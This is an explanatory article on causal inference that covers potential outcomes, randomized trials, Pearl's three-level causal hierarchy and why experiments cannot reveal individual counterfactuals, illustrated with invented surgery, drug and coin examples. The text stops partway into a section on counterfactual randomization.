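# Individual counterfactuals and population interventions: why experiments cannot show what would have happened to one unit

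## What is the fundamental problem of causal inference?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of causes, such as how much a drug lengthens life or a job-training course raises wages. It usually defines an effect by comparing what happens to a person who gets a treatment with what would have happened to that same person, over the same period, without it. Only one of the two ever happens, so they can't both be observed. Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). A larger study doesn't remove the problem, because each additional participant also either gets the treatment or doesn't. A good experiment can estimate the average effect over many people, which is enough for many purposes, but that average doesn't show whether the drug is the reason a particular patient is alive.

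### Units, treatments and potential outcomes

A unit is a single thing, such as a patient, firm, classroom or plot of land, at a particular time. It gets the treatment, and someone measures its outcome. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, count the same person at two different times as two units and call merging them "a fundamental mistake".

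Suppose a unit can receive either a treatment or no treatment (or either a new treatment or the standard one). It then has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), whichever treatment the unit actually got. This is different from a before-and-after comparison. A headache that goes away an hour after an aspirin might have gone away anyway, so the drop in pain may not be the effect of the aspirin.

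Stef van Buuren's textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* illustrates the problem with eight invented patients. Each has either a new kind of surgery (the treatment) or the standard kind, and the outcome is the number of years the patient lives afterwards. John, Caren and Joyce get the new surgery. In the table, a question mark stands for an outcome that nobody will ever see. Because the patients are invented, the table can also give the value of that outcome.

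| Patient | Surgery | Y(1): years with new surgery | Y(0): years with standard surgery | Number behind the "?" | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | new | 14 | ? | 13 | +1 |
| Caren | new | 0 | ? | 6 | −6 |
| Joyce | new | 1 | ? | 4 | −3 |
| Robert | standard | ? | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Ruth | standard | ? | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Nick | standard | ? | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| Peter | standard | ? | 8 | 10 | +2 |
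| Torey | standard | ? | 8 | 9 | +1 |

A hospital's records would contain the first four columns, which give one outcome for each patient and no individual effects. Joyce lived one year after the new surgery and would have lived four after the standard one, but her doctors can observe only the first of these outcomes. At least half of the information needed to calculate individual effects is missing in any such study, as van Buuren points out, and all of it is missing before the surgeries.

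The table treats both numbers in each row as fixed from the start, like the patient's age, so the choice of surgery only determines which one we observe. Greenland and Robins (2009) concede in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* that this feature has caused consternation and drawn "vigorous attacks", but they reply that the critics have produced no real example in which the model gave misleading results.

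The idea is much older than Holland's name for the problem. In 1923 the statistician Jerzy Neyman wrote a paper on crop trials, published in English in 1990 as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Each crop variety has a potential yield on every plot. Neyman pictured one urn per variety, holding one ball per plot, each marked with the yield that variety would give on that plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes that plot's balls disappear from all the others, because a farmer can sow a plot with only one variety.

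For half a century this notation stayed with randomized experiments. According to Donald Rubin's *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008), people who studied nonrandomized data wrote a single symbol for the outcome they observed. That symbol leaves out the potential outcomes they did not observe. Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) extended potential outcomes to nonrandomized studies. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), Rubin recalls Neyman telling him in Berkeley that he did not really believe in statistical inference about causes outside randomized experiments. Holland called the framework "Rubin's model", and Greenland and Robins accuse him of having "thoroughly botched the model's history" by doing so. Holland did add that Rubin himself would trace the ideas back to the statistician R. A.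 Fisher.

### Holland's two examples and his two responses

Holland considers a unit u that could receive either a treatment t or a control condition c. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes, so it is "impossible to observe the effect of t on u". He emphasizes the word "observe" and gives two examples to show why.

A fourth grader could spend a year in either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, with a test at the end. The child can take only one programme that year, so the school gets only one of the two possible scores and can never observe the new programme's effect on this child.

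Holland admits that if he flicked a light switch once and the light came on, he would be inclined to think he knew both outcomes, with and without the flick. He still observes only one of them. He infers the other from his belief that the light would have stayed off if he had not touched the switch. If the light had been going on and off for no apparent reason beforehand, he would lose that belief, and his knowledge of the effect with it. The switch differs from the child only in how good the assumptions are, since the observations are equally incomplete for both. Most everyday causal knowledge is like that of the light switch, which is probably why the fundamental problem sounds like a quibble on first hearing.

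Holland saw two general ways to proceed despite this problem. The first, which he calls the scientific solution, fills in the missing outcome by assuming that moments, or units, are alike. A scientist who knows a piece of laboratory equipment well may believe that its untreated reading from this morning equals the reading it would give now without treatment. She applies the treatment, takes a new reading and subtracts. The same reasoning works across two specimens if careful preparation has made it plausible that they would respond identically. Holland thinks science has made great progress this way, but he also considers the assumption untestable. Checking it directly would require the missing observation.

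The statistical solution replaces the individual effect with the average effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a whole population. For van Buuren's patients the average effect is −2 years, but no patient in the table loses exactly two years, and three gain. Holland warns that if the effects vary a lot and one particular unit is of interest, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

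### Why random assignment recovers the average

Every row of the table is incomplete, and yet the average of its last column is within reach. Write T = 1 for the units that get the treatment and T = 0 for the rest, Y for the outcome on record, and E for an average over the population. Then, if a lottery decides who gets the treatment:

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

$$E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)] = E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0]$$

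The top line holds by arithmetic, because the mean of a column of differences equals the difference between the means of the two columns. Nobody has to know which Y(1) goes with which Y(0). With the question marks filled in, the eight patients average 5 years under the new surgery and 7 under the standard one. The difference, −2, is also the mean of the eight individual effects.

The hospital needs the lottery to estimate the averages in the bottom line. It knows Y(1) only for the patients who had the new surgery, and their mean generally need not match the mean of Y(1) over all patients. A lottery assigns the surgery without regard to either potential outcome, so the treated patients are a random sample of the Y(1) column and the untreated patients are a random sample of the Y(0) column.

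This comparison could mislead if surgeons chose by eye who got the new operation. If they had picked the three hardiest patients, John, Peter and Torey, those three would have lived 11 years on average and the other five 5.4 years. The operation would have appeared to add 5.6 years, although it actually shortens life by two years on average.

A lottery could pick the same three patients by bad luck. There are 56 ways of choosing three patients out of eight, and across them the difference between the two recorded means runs from −7.3 to +5.6. In 12 of the 56, the harmful surgery looks beneficial. Averaged over all 56, the difference is exactly −2, the true average effect, so the estimate is unbiased, a property that Neyman derived for his urns. The allocation in the table gives 5 − 6.6 = −1.6, which is close. Greenland and Robins stress that a fair procedure can still give an unbalanced result,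 since any particular draw may leave the older or sicker patients on one side. In a large trial such imbalances tend to be small, and the estimate approaches the average effect. Adding patients makes the estimate more precise, but each added patient still has one outcome that is never observed.

If a treatment adds the same amount to every unit's outcome, the average effect is also each unit's individual effect. Holland calls this the assumption of constant effect and suggests partially checking it by estimating the average effect in several subgroups. The assumption is false if the true averages differ, but only plausible if they agree, because effects may still vary within each subgroup. Van Buuren thinks mainstream statistics accepted constant effects without saying so. Neyman knew that effects could differ from plot to plot, but in a 1935 passage that van Buuren quotes, he held that so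 long as the average yields are identical, the question of separate plots "seems to be uninteresting and academic".

### What the notation takes for granted

Writing a patient's potential outcomes as two numbers, Y(1) and Y(0), assumes that each treatment has only one version, or that all its versions lead to the same outcome. Imbens and Rubin imagine two aspirin tablets, one fresh and the other so old that it has lost its strength. Both are "aspirin", so a person's outcome with aspirin has no single value. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, gives a harder case, the effect of lowering someone's body mass index. Diet, exercise and bariatric surgery all lower it but may affect life span quite differently, so the potential outcome is undefined until somebody specifies the method.

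The notation also requires that one unit's outcome not depend on what other units get. Vaccination breaks this condition, since a person whose neighbours have all had a perfect vaccine gains nothing from being vaccinated. Imbens and Rubin also describe two people with headaches in one room, where one will get no relief until the other takes an aspirin and stops complaining. Each person then has four potential outcomes, depending on who takes an aspirin. If van Buuren's eight patients affected one another like this, each would have 2⁸ = 256 potential outcomes, and the surgery's effect on Joyce could depend on which of the other seven had surgery.

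Rubin called the two conditions together the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. Random assignment doesn't guarantee either of them. In some early trials of AIDS drugs, many patients shared their pills with other participants, hoping that nobody would be left with only a placebo. Good design helps. For example, agricultural researchers leave unfertilized strips between plots so that fertilizer doesn't leach across. But even an experiment built to measure interference, with each pair of people in a separate room, assumes that the pairs don't affect each other. The fundamental problem remains even if both conditions hold completely.

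### Four response types and two populations

The problem is easiest to see with a yes-or-no outcome such as survival. Each patient then belongs to one of four response types: helped (survives only with the treatment), harmed (survives only without it), survives either way, or dies either way. *Model-free causal inference of binary experimental data* (2017) explains that the counts of these four types summarize the full list of potential outcomes and capture everything about the treatment's effect on the outcome. The individual effect is +1 for the helped, −1 for the harmed and 0 for everyone else. So if a drug raises survival by 20 percentage points, no patient has an individual effect of 0.2, and the assumption of constant effect is false.

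Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, constructed two groups of patients, populations A and B, that differ sharply in their response types.

| Response type | With treatment | Without treatment | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | survives | dies | 20% | 50% |
| Harmed | dies | survives | 0% | 30% |
| Survives either way | survives | survives | 40% | 10% |
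| Dies either way | dies | dies | 40% | 10% |

If everyone gets the treatment, the survivors are the people it helps plus those who survive either way: 20 + 40 = 60% in population A and 50 + 10 = 60% in population B. If nobody gets it, the survivors are the people it would have harmed plus those who survive either way: 0 + 40 = 40% in A and 30 + 10 = 40% in B. The average effect, the share helped minus the share harmed, is 20 percentage points in both.

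If we ran a randomized trial in each population with a thousand patients per arm, about 600 treated patients and 400 untreated patients would survive in each trial. The drug kills nobody in A who would otherwise have lived, while in B it kills three people in ten, yet a statistician with both sets of records could not tell which population was which. Even a million patients per arm would not help, because the survival rates in both trials would only get closer to 60% and 40%.

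She has the marginal distributions of the outcomes but lacks their joint distribution. The marginal distributions describe Y(1) and Y(0) separately, and here they show that 60% survive with the drug and 40% survive without it. The joint distribution describes how the two outcomes pair up within the same patients. In population A, everyone who would survive without the drug would also survive with it. In population B, three quarters of the people who would survive without the drug would die if they took it. Each arm of a trial is a fair sample of one marginal distribution, but no patient is in both arms, so the trial never records a pair. The shares of the four possible pairs must add up to 100%, so three numbers are needed to determine them, and a trial supplies only two, the survival rates in each arm.

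A trial report usually has a four-cell table that counts treated and untreated patients by whether they lived or died. Each cell combines two response types, although the table resembles one that separates them. The treated survivors, for example, are a mix of patients the treatment saved and patients who would have survived anyway.

Neyman ran into the missing pairing in 1923, when he was working out how precisely a field trial compares two varieties. With m plots on the field, he found that the variance of the difference between the two average yields is

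$$\operatorname{var}(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2) = \operatorname{var}(\bar{x}_1) + \operatorname{var}(\bar{x}_2) + \frac{2\, r\, \sigma_1 \sigma_2}{m-1}$$

where σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each variety's potential yield varies from plot to plot, and r is the correlation between the two varieties' potential yields on the same plot. The harvest gives estimates of σ₁ and σ₂. An estimate of r would need both varieties on one plot at once, and he saw no direct way to get one. His advice was to take r = 1, which is right if both varieties react to the soil in the same way. It is also the value that makes the variance largest, so the usual cost of a wrong guess is a margin of error that is too wide. That is a tolerable price when the target is the average effect, because r changes only the precision of the estimate. The share of patients whom a drug harms is itself a feature of the pairing, and there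 the choice of r changes the answer.

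## How does asking what a treatment does differ from asking what would have happened to one person?

An interventional question is about what would happen if everyone received a given treatment, whatever has happened so far. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened to the same individual under another treatment, given what did happen. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with an example from a textbook by Peters and colleagues. A player who is offered 10,000 dollars for calling a coin flip correctly calls heads, and the coin lands tails. The interventional answer is that calling heads rather than tails makes no difference on average, since each wins half the time. It is also true, as the counterfactual answer, that calling heads cost the player 10,000 dollars on this flip, because tails would have won.

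### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl places these two kinds of question above ordinary prediction in a three-level hierarchy. His note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* matches prediction from records with seeing, interventional questions with doing, and counterfactual questions with imagining.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through all the levels with one invented drug. A quarter of their patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and 70% of resistant patients survive without it. For everyone else the drug is deadly: all who take it die, while 30% of those who go without survive. Doctors cannot see resistance, so they prescribe by a symptom, high blood pressure, which 95% of resistant patients have and nobody else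 does. They give the drug to 90% of patients with the symptom and to 10% of patients without it. Among 10,000 patients, the expected numbers are:

| Patients | Took the drug | Survived on it | Went without | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant (2,500) | 2,150 | 2,150 | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant (7,500) | 750 | 0 | 6,750 | 2,025 |
| All (10,000) | 2,900 | 2,150 | 7,100 | 2,270 |

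Each level of the hierarchy has its own question about this drug, and its own notation.

| Level | Notation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | $P(y \mid x)$ | How many of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who went without |
| Doing | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody did |
| Imagining | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | Of the patients who went without and died, how many would have survived on the drug? | 2% |

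X is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and the lowercase letters are particular values of them. do(x) means setting the treatment to x for everybody instead of leaving the choice to the doctors. In the bottom row, $y_x$ means that the outcome would be y under treatment x, also written Y(x) = y. The primes mark what actually happened, so x′ is "no drug" and y′ is "died".

In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, but only 25% of the population would survive if everyone took it. The records mislead because doctors mostly give the drug to the patients it helps. A different question is what would have happened to the patients who went without the drug if they had taken it. Of the 4,830 who died, only the 105 who were resistant, about 2%, would have lived. Of the 2,270 who survived, 2,025, or 89%, would have died. The doctors therefore chose well, which can't be learned from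 either survival rate.

Pearl holds that information from one level can answer questions at that level or below it, but not above it. A shop's sales records at today's price don't show what customers would do if the price doubled. An experiment with the doubled price would show that, but no experiment can show how people who have already taken a drug would have fared without it. If we knew how each patient would have fared under each treatment, however, we could work out the result of any trial of those treatments.

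### The model behind the answers

Bareinboim and colleagues could fill in the bottom row only because they had invented the whole mechanism, in the form of a structural causal model. This is a set of equations giving each variable's value from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Formally it has four parts:

$$M = \langle U, V, F, P(U) \rangle, \qquad v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

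V contains the variables that someone could record, here blood pressure, the drug and survival. U contains background factors, such as resistance, that come from outside the model. F contains one equation for each recorded variable, which gives its value $v_i$ from its direct causes $pa_i$ among the other recorded variables and from its own background factors $u_i$. P(U) describes how common each combination of background factors is. The arrow replaces an equals sign because the dependence runs one way, so changing the drug can change survival but not the reverse.

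In such a model, a patient is one setting u of all the background factors. Once u is fixed, the equations determine every other variable. Every probability in the model is therefore a sum of P(u) over some group of patients.

To answer a seeing question, we run the equations for every u and add up the probabilities of the values of u that produce the pattern. To answer a doing question, we replace only the treatment's equation with a constant and repeat the calculation. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with two dice, where X is their sum and Y is the first number minus the second. If we see a sum of 2, both dice must show a one, so Y is 0. If the person announcing the results declares the sum to be 2 whatever the dice show, the dice don't change and Y is still 0 with probability 1/6.

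For an imagining question, run two versions of the equations on the same patients:

$$P(y_x, y'_{x'}) = \sum_{u:\; Y_x(u)=y,\; Y_{x'}(u)=y'} P(u)$$

The sum is over the patients who would have outcome y under treatment x and outcome y′ under treatment x′. We get the 2% in the table by taking the patients whose real record is "no drug, died", switching their treatment in the altered equations, and counting those who then survive.

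Because the same background factors u go into both versions, the result applies to an individual. Survival rates such as 25% and 40% don't include u, so they don't show how one patient's two outcomes are related. Partly for this reason, Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*, prefers equations with hidden factors to models with built-in randomness. He argues that a purely probabilistic model cannot define the chance that one event happened because of another. However, inferring a patient's background factors from their record requires the equations, which a doctor does not have for a real drug.

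### Two models that agree on every experiment

No experiment, however good, can supply the equations. Pearl proves this with an example that uses two coins. Suppose a randomized trial is so large that sampling error disappears, and half the patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. Joe took the treatment and died. The trial cannot show whether he would have died without it.

Let the treatment X be a fair coin and let a background factor U be another, independent fair coin. Pearl writes 1 for death, but here, as in the retelling by Bareinboim and colleagues, Y = 1 means that the patient survives. The two models differ only in the equation for Y:

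$$\text{Model 1: } Y = U \qquad\qquad \text{Model 2: } Y = XU + (1-X)(1-U)$$

In model 1, the treatment does nothing to anyone. In model 2, Y equals U for a treated patient and 1 − U for an untreated one, so the treatment reverses every patient's outcome. Model 2 is the coin game from the start of this section, where X is the call, U is the coin, and the player wins if they match. All four combinations of X and U are equally likely.

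| X | U | Model 1: Y(1) | Model 1: Y(0) | Model 1: recorded Y | Model 2: Y(1) | Model 2: Y(0) | Model 2: recorded Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An observer could record four combinations (treated and survived, treated and died, untreated and survived, untreated and died). Each appears in exactly one row under either model, so each has probability 1/4. If an experimenter treats everyone, Y equals U in both models, and half survive. If the experimenter treats nobody, Y equals U in model 1 and 1 − U in model 2, but half still survive in both because one minus a fair coin is also a fair coin. If an experimenter could force the outcome itself, X would remain a fair coin in both models, and setting both variables would leave nothing to vary. These are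 all the possible experiments on two variables, and the models agree on all of them.

Joe's record is X = 1 and Y = 0, which puts him in the third row under either model, with U = 0. The models give opposite answers about him:

$$P(Y_0 = 1 \mid X = 1, Y = 0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{in model 1} \\ 1 & \text{in model 2} \end{cases}$$

If model 1 is true, Joe was certain to die with or without the treatment. If model 2 is true, the treatment killed him.

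As with populations A and B, a bigger trial cannot break the tie, because both models imply the same survival rates. Nor does it help to start out favouring one model and update by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{model 1} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{model 2} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{model 1})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{model 2})} \times \frac{P(\text{model 1})}{P(\text{model 2})}$$

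Every possible data set has the same probability under both models, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. A statistician should therefore give the two models the same odds after the trial as before it.

Pearl points out that the same difficulty arises if we ask what percentage of all the patients who died under treatment would have recovered without it, because nobody tested any of those patients without it. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, show how to build models between the two above. The construction starts with model 1, where half the patients survive either way and half die either way. It takes a share ε of all patients from each half, and makes one of these shares helped and the other harmed. The survival rate stays at one half in both arms. The patients who die under treatment now consist of ε harmed and ½ − ε who die either way, so the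 probability that the treatment killed Joe is ε/½ = 2ε. As ε runs from 0 to ½, this probability takes every value from 0 to 1 without changing the trial's results.

A player who makes the wrong call in the coin game knows the other call would have won because the coin is visible. Similarly, if a blood test revealed U, the trial would distinguish the two models. Among patients with U = 0, everyone would die in both arms under model 1, while under model 2 the treated would die and the untreated would live. So the proof holds for a given set of recorded variables. Measuring more can help, but only to the extent that the new measurements supply the information in U.

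Pearl also disagrees with statisticians who consider the question about Joe metaphysical. He notes that in this trial, among treated patients who died, the share who would have recovered untreated must equal the share of untreated survivors who will die if treated later. The two shares are equal because each group is half of its arm and contains that arm's harmed patients. An experimenter could treat the survivors, and if they all died, that would be strong evidence for model 2. However, the test bears on Joe only if each survivor would respond to the later treatment as he would have responded the first time, and the original trial contains no evidence about that.

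### How typical the two coins are

A pair of fair coins might look like a rigged example. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that it is the normal case, in a result they call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Write M ∼₂ M′ if two models with the same recorded variables agree on every seeing and doing probability, and M ∼₃ M′ if they also agree on every imagining probability. Relative to a true model M*, the imagining level collapses into the doing level if

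$$M^* \sim_2 M \;\Rightarrow\; M^* \sim_3 M \quad \text{for every model } M$$

If that held, then a scientist with the results of all possible experiments could pick any model that fitted them and read off the right answer to every counterfactual question. The theorem is that the models for which any level collapses into a lower one form a set of measure zero:

$$\lambda\,\{M^* : \text{some level collapses relative to } M^*\} = 0$$

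Here λ is Lebesgue measure, which extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions, and models that agree on every counterfactual count as a single point. The levels almost always stay distinct, meaning that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one where a level collapses.

In the simplest case, a randomized trial with a yes-or-no outcome, the shares of the four response types add up to 100%, so all the possible populations fill a solid tetrahedron, with a population of one pure type at each corner. The two survival rates determine all four shares only when one of the rates is exactly 0% or 100%. Those populations lie on four of the tetrahedron's six edges, which take up none of its volume. For any other population, one can move small, equal shares of patients from the two "either way" types into the "helped" and "harmed" types, or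 back, without changing either survival rate. The general proof uses a similar step, exchanging the potential outcomes of two sorts of patient with some small probability.

In some models, experiments do determine the counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which U is a fair coin, X copies U, and Y copies X. If X is treatment and Y is survival, every treated patient lives and every untreated patient dies. Each potential outcome is then the same for everybody, so any model that fits the experiments gives the same counterfactuals. Holland's light switch is another example. "Almost always" describes the space of possible models, not how often exceptions occur in the world, since the world's mechanisms were not drawn from a smooth distribution. Passive data, by contrast, never determine the results of every experiment, because for any model there is another that matches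 all its passive data and differs on some experiment.

The theorem shows that experiments cannot answer all counterfactual questions without further assumptions. It does not show that these questions have no answers, a misreading that a footnote to the theorem warns against. Scientists sometimes know the equations, as in physics and molecular biology, and partial knowledge of the mechanism can be enough to answer particular questions. Experiments may also confine a counterfactual quantity to a narrow range, and special designs let researchers sample some counterfactual quantities directly.

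*Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a case of this last kind. A casino has three slot machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2, which on a given day win 60%, 40% and 20% of the time in some order. Suppose the casino predicts each customer's choice of machine from their mood and always gives that machine the 40% setting. Customers who choose for themselves then win 40% of the time on every machine. Customers assigned at random also win 40% of the time, the average of the three settings. Yet in the paper's model, a customer who played machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0.

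Suppose an analyst knows that nothing hidden, such as mood, influences both the choice and the payout. Then the people who chose machine 2 are a fair sample of all customers, and they would have won on machine 0 as often as anyone else, which is 40% of the time. This answers a counterfactual question, $P(y_x \mid x')$, from ordinary data and one assumption. The same assumption is not enough to answer the question about Joe. In both of Pearl's models an independent coin flip assigns the treatment, so nothing hidden influences both treatment and outcome, yet the models still give completely different answers. Joe's question is harder because it takes account of his outcome, which is evidence about U, as well as his treatment, while the casino question takes account only of the customer's choice.

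### Unobserved, not identified, untestable

People who say that we can never know what would have happened may mean that the outcome is unobserved, that the quantity is not identified, or that the answer is untestable. An outcome is unobserved if nobody recorded it, as is the case for one potential outcome of every unit. A quantity is not identified if two models that fit all the available kinds of data, and satisfy the assumptions being made, give it different values. An answer is untestable if no data could count against it.

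A quantity can be identified even when some of the outcomes that define it are unobserved, as the average effect is in a randomized trial. In exceptional cases, even a single patient's missing outcome can be identified. If no untreated patient ever survives, for example, then a treated patient who survived would have died without the treatment.

Data can refute some claims about a quantity that they do not identify. The trials of populations A and B do not identify the share of patients whom the drug helps, but they rule out the claim that it helps only 10%. The average effect of 20 points is the share helped minus the share harmed, so the share helped must be at least 20%.

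An assumption can identify a quantity even when data can't prove the assumption. If we assume that the drug harms nobody, the share helped is exactly 20%. Trial data could refute that assumption, for instance if fewer patients survived with the drug than without it. But they can't prove it, because population B has the same survival rates even though the drug harms 30% of the people in it. Ibeling and Icard proved a general version of this. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests whose chance of accepting it when it is true approaches 1 as the data grow, while the chance of wrongly accepting it stays below a fixed limit. No hypothesis that would let us draw arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from experiments is verifiable in this sense, even if we could run every possible experiment without limit.

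Ibeling and Icard's result also applies to the exceptions to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. No trial can verify that the survival rate without treatment is exactly zero, because even if all ten thousand untreated patients die, the true rate could still be one in a million. This may matter little in practice, since the result concerns exact answers and statistical proof, which doctors often don't need. If at most one untreated patient in ten thousand survives, and 60% of treated patients do, then at least 99.98% of the treated survivors would have died without the treatment.

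### Which information a question needs

Wu and Wang turn the hierarchy into a test for any causal quantity by asking what one would have to know about the potential outcomes to calculate it.

| What the quantity depends on | Examples | What it takes beyond a randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| The marginal distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) | Average effect, subgroup average effect, ratio of survival rates, difference between the two medians | Nothing |
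| The joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0) | Share helped, share harmed, probability of necessity, spread of individual effects | An assumption about how the two outcomes pair up, or else a range in place of a number |
| One unit's own outcomes | The effect of the surgery on Joyce, whether Joe would have lived | An assumption that links this unit's recorded outcome to its missing one |

The probability of necessity is the probability that a treated unit that had the outcome would not have had it without the treatment. In the invented drug example, all patients who took the drug and lived were resistant, and 30% of resistant patients die without it, so the probability that the drug was necessary for their survival is 30%. The same row includes the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who would act after hearing a message, among those who would not act without hearing it.

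A difference between medians compares the middle patient under one treatment with the middle patient under the other, and they may be different people. Wang and colleagues warn that such a difference therefore need not match the effect on anybody. Van Buuren's eight surgery patients have a median of 2.5 years under the new surgery and 6 years under the standard one, a difference of −3.5 years, while the median of their eight individual effects is −3 years. A trial identifies the −3.5, but the −3 depends on which outcomes under the two surgeries belong to the same patient.

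The hierarchy's notation can also make a question look harder than it is. The average effect on people who actually got the treatment includes the term E[Y(0) | X = 1], the average outcome that treated people would have had without treatment. The term looks counterfactual because it conditions on treatment but takes the outcome without treatment. Wu and Wang place the effect in the top row because it needs only the marginal distributions of the two potential outcomes among treated people. In a randomized trial, it equals the ordinary average effect. They add that people who classify it as counterfactual can still agree with them about whether the data identify it.

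Conversely, a question about mechanisms can look as if an experiment could settle it when it is actually counterfactual. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and also acts on the heart directly. Researchers may want to know how patients would fare if they took the drug but their blood pressure stayed where it would have been without it. That outcome combines two incompatible situations, taking the drug and not taking it, so Wu and Wang put it at the counterfactual level. An experiment can compare patients with and without the drug while holding everyone's blood pressure at one fixed value, provided there is a sensible way to hold it there. That is a different question and can have a different answer.

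### Smaller groups and single forecasts

Doctors usually try to get from the population to the patient by narrowing the group: not "patients" but women over 60 with high blood pressure and a certain gene. This leads to the subgroup average effect,

$$\tau(w) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid W = w\,]$$

where W lists whatever the doctor knows about the patient before treatment. The subgroup average effect is often much more useful than the overall average, but it is still an average, and it still depends only on marginal distributions. Wu and Wang present populations A and B as two subgroups of a single population, so a doctor who looked up the effect in either would find the same 20 points. They also describe a subgroup of ten people with an average effect of 0.1. A common rule is to treat everyone in a subgroup whose average effect is positive. If five of the ten have an effect of +1 and the other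 five have −0.8, the average is indeed 0.1, and the rule harms half of them.

Better measurement helps but doesn't remove this limit. Suppose someone developed a test for resistance in the invented drug example. Among resistant patients, the drug raises survival from 70% to 100%, a subgroup average effect of 30 points. It saves 30% of them, and the other 70% would have lived anyway. This split is exact only because every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, so the drug can't have killed any of them. A resistant patient who took the drug and lived still can't learn from the test whether the drug saved her. She would need a further test for whatever determines which resistant patients die without the drug.

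In the exceptional, deterministic case, such tests could continue until every outcome within a subgroup was certain, and the subgroup average would then equal each member's individual effect. Otherwise, each new test gives an average over fewer people, and the data run out before the subgroup shrinks to one person. A trial can estimate a subgroup's effect only if the subgroup includes both treated and untreated patients. If a subgroup contains only Joyce, who had the new surgery, there is nobody to compare her with.

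By contrast, we can check a forecast for one patient under one treatment by giving the treatment and observing the outcome. This relies on what Wang and colleagues call the consistency assumption, which says that if a unit receives treatment x, its recorded outcome Y equals its potential outcome Y(x). If a surgeon predicts that Joyce will live three years after the new surgery and she lives one, the forecast was off by two years. Checking probability forecasts takes more patients. Of all the patients to whom a surgeon gives a 70% chance of surviving the year, about 70% should survive it. Similarly, randomly assigning treatment within a subgroup can check a forecast of the treatment's average effect in that subgroup.

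A record of correct forecasts cannot show who is right about an individual effect. Suppose two surgeons both correctly predict that Joyce will live one year after the new surgery. One believes she would have lived four years after the standard operation, and the other believes she would have died within months. They disagree about whether the new surgery was good for her, but their forecasting records are identical. With Pearl's two models, seeing more patients would not settle the disagreement. A doctor who believes model 1 and a doctor who believes model 2 would both have told Joe that his chance of survival was 50% with the treatment and 50% without it. They would tell every later patient the same and score equally well, while disagreeing about the treatment's effect on each of them.

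## Can any counterfactual quantity be measured directly?

Some counterfactual quantities can be measured directly, although Y(1) and Y(0) can't both be observed for one unit. Researchers long assumed that experiments couldn't measure anything above the doing level of Pearl's hierarchy. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, gave the usual reason, which is that no experiment can both give a person a treatment and not give it to them. They therefore worked out which counterfactual probabilities can be inferred from ordinary experiments. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, showed that an experimenter can sometimes measure a counterfactual quantity directly, without inferring it.

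A distribution is called realizable if some sequence of physical actions on each unit draws samples from it. This is different from being identified, which means that the quantity can be calculated from other data.

### One pass through each mechanism

Each equation in a structural causal model stands for a physical process, or mechanism. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a unit can go through any given mechanism at most once. Suppose a patient takes a drug and gets a side effect that depends on the drug and on the patient's hidden state of health. Nobody can go back and send the same patient through the same reaction without the drug. An antidote might clear the drug from the body, but the patient may have developed a tolerance by then. A second test would then involve a new unit with unknown background factors.

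The fundamental problem follows from this premise. Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes that the same mechanism produces when the treatment is 1 and when it is 0. To record both for one unit, an experimenter would have to run that unit's mechanism twice. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no experiment can measure both for one unit in any causal diagram where the treatment affects the outcome, however finely the experimenter can intervene.

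Holland's version of the problem concerns one unit and two treatments, whereas the new premise concerns one unit and one mechanism. Most units go through several mechanisms. For example, one mechanism produces a doctor's decision to prescribe, and another determines whether the patient survives. The premise therefore allows an experiment that lets the first mechanism run naturally and intervenes on the second.

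### Recording a choice and then overriding it

An ordinary trial assigns treatment at random instead of letting the doctor decide, so nobody learns what the doctor would have chosen. Raghavan and Bareinboim credit a 2015 paper by Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl with a procedure that keeps this information, and call their own general version counterfactual randomization.

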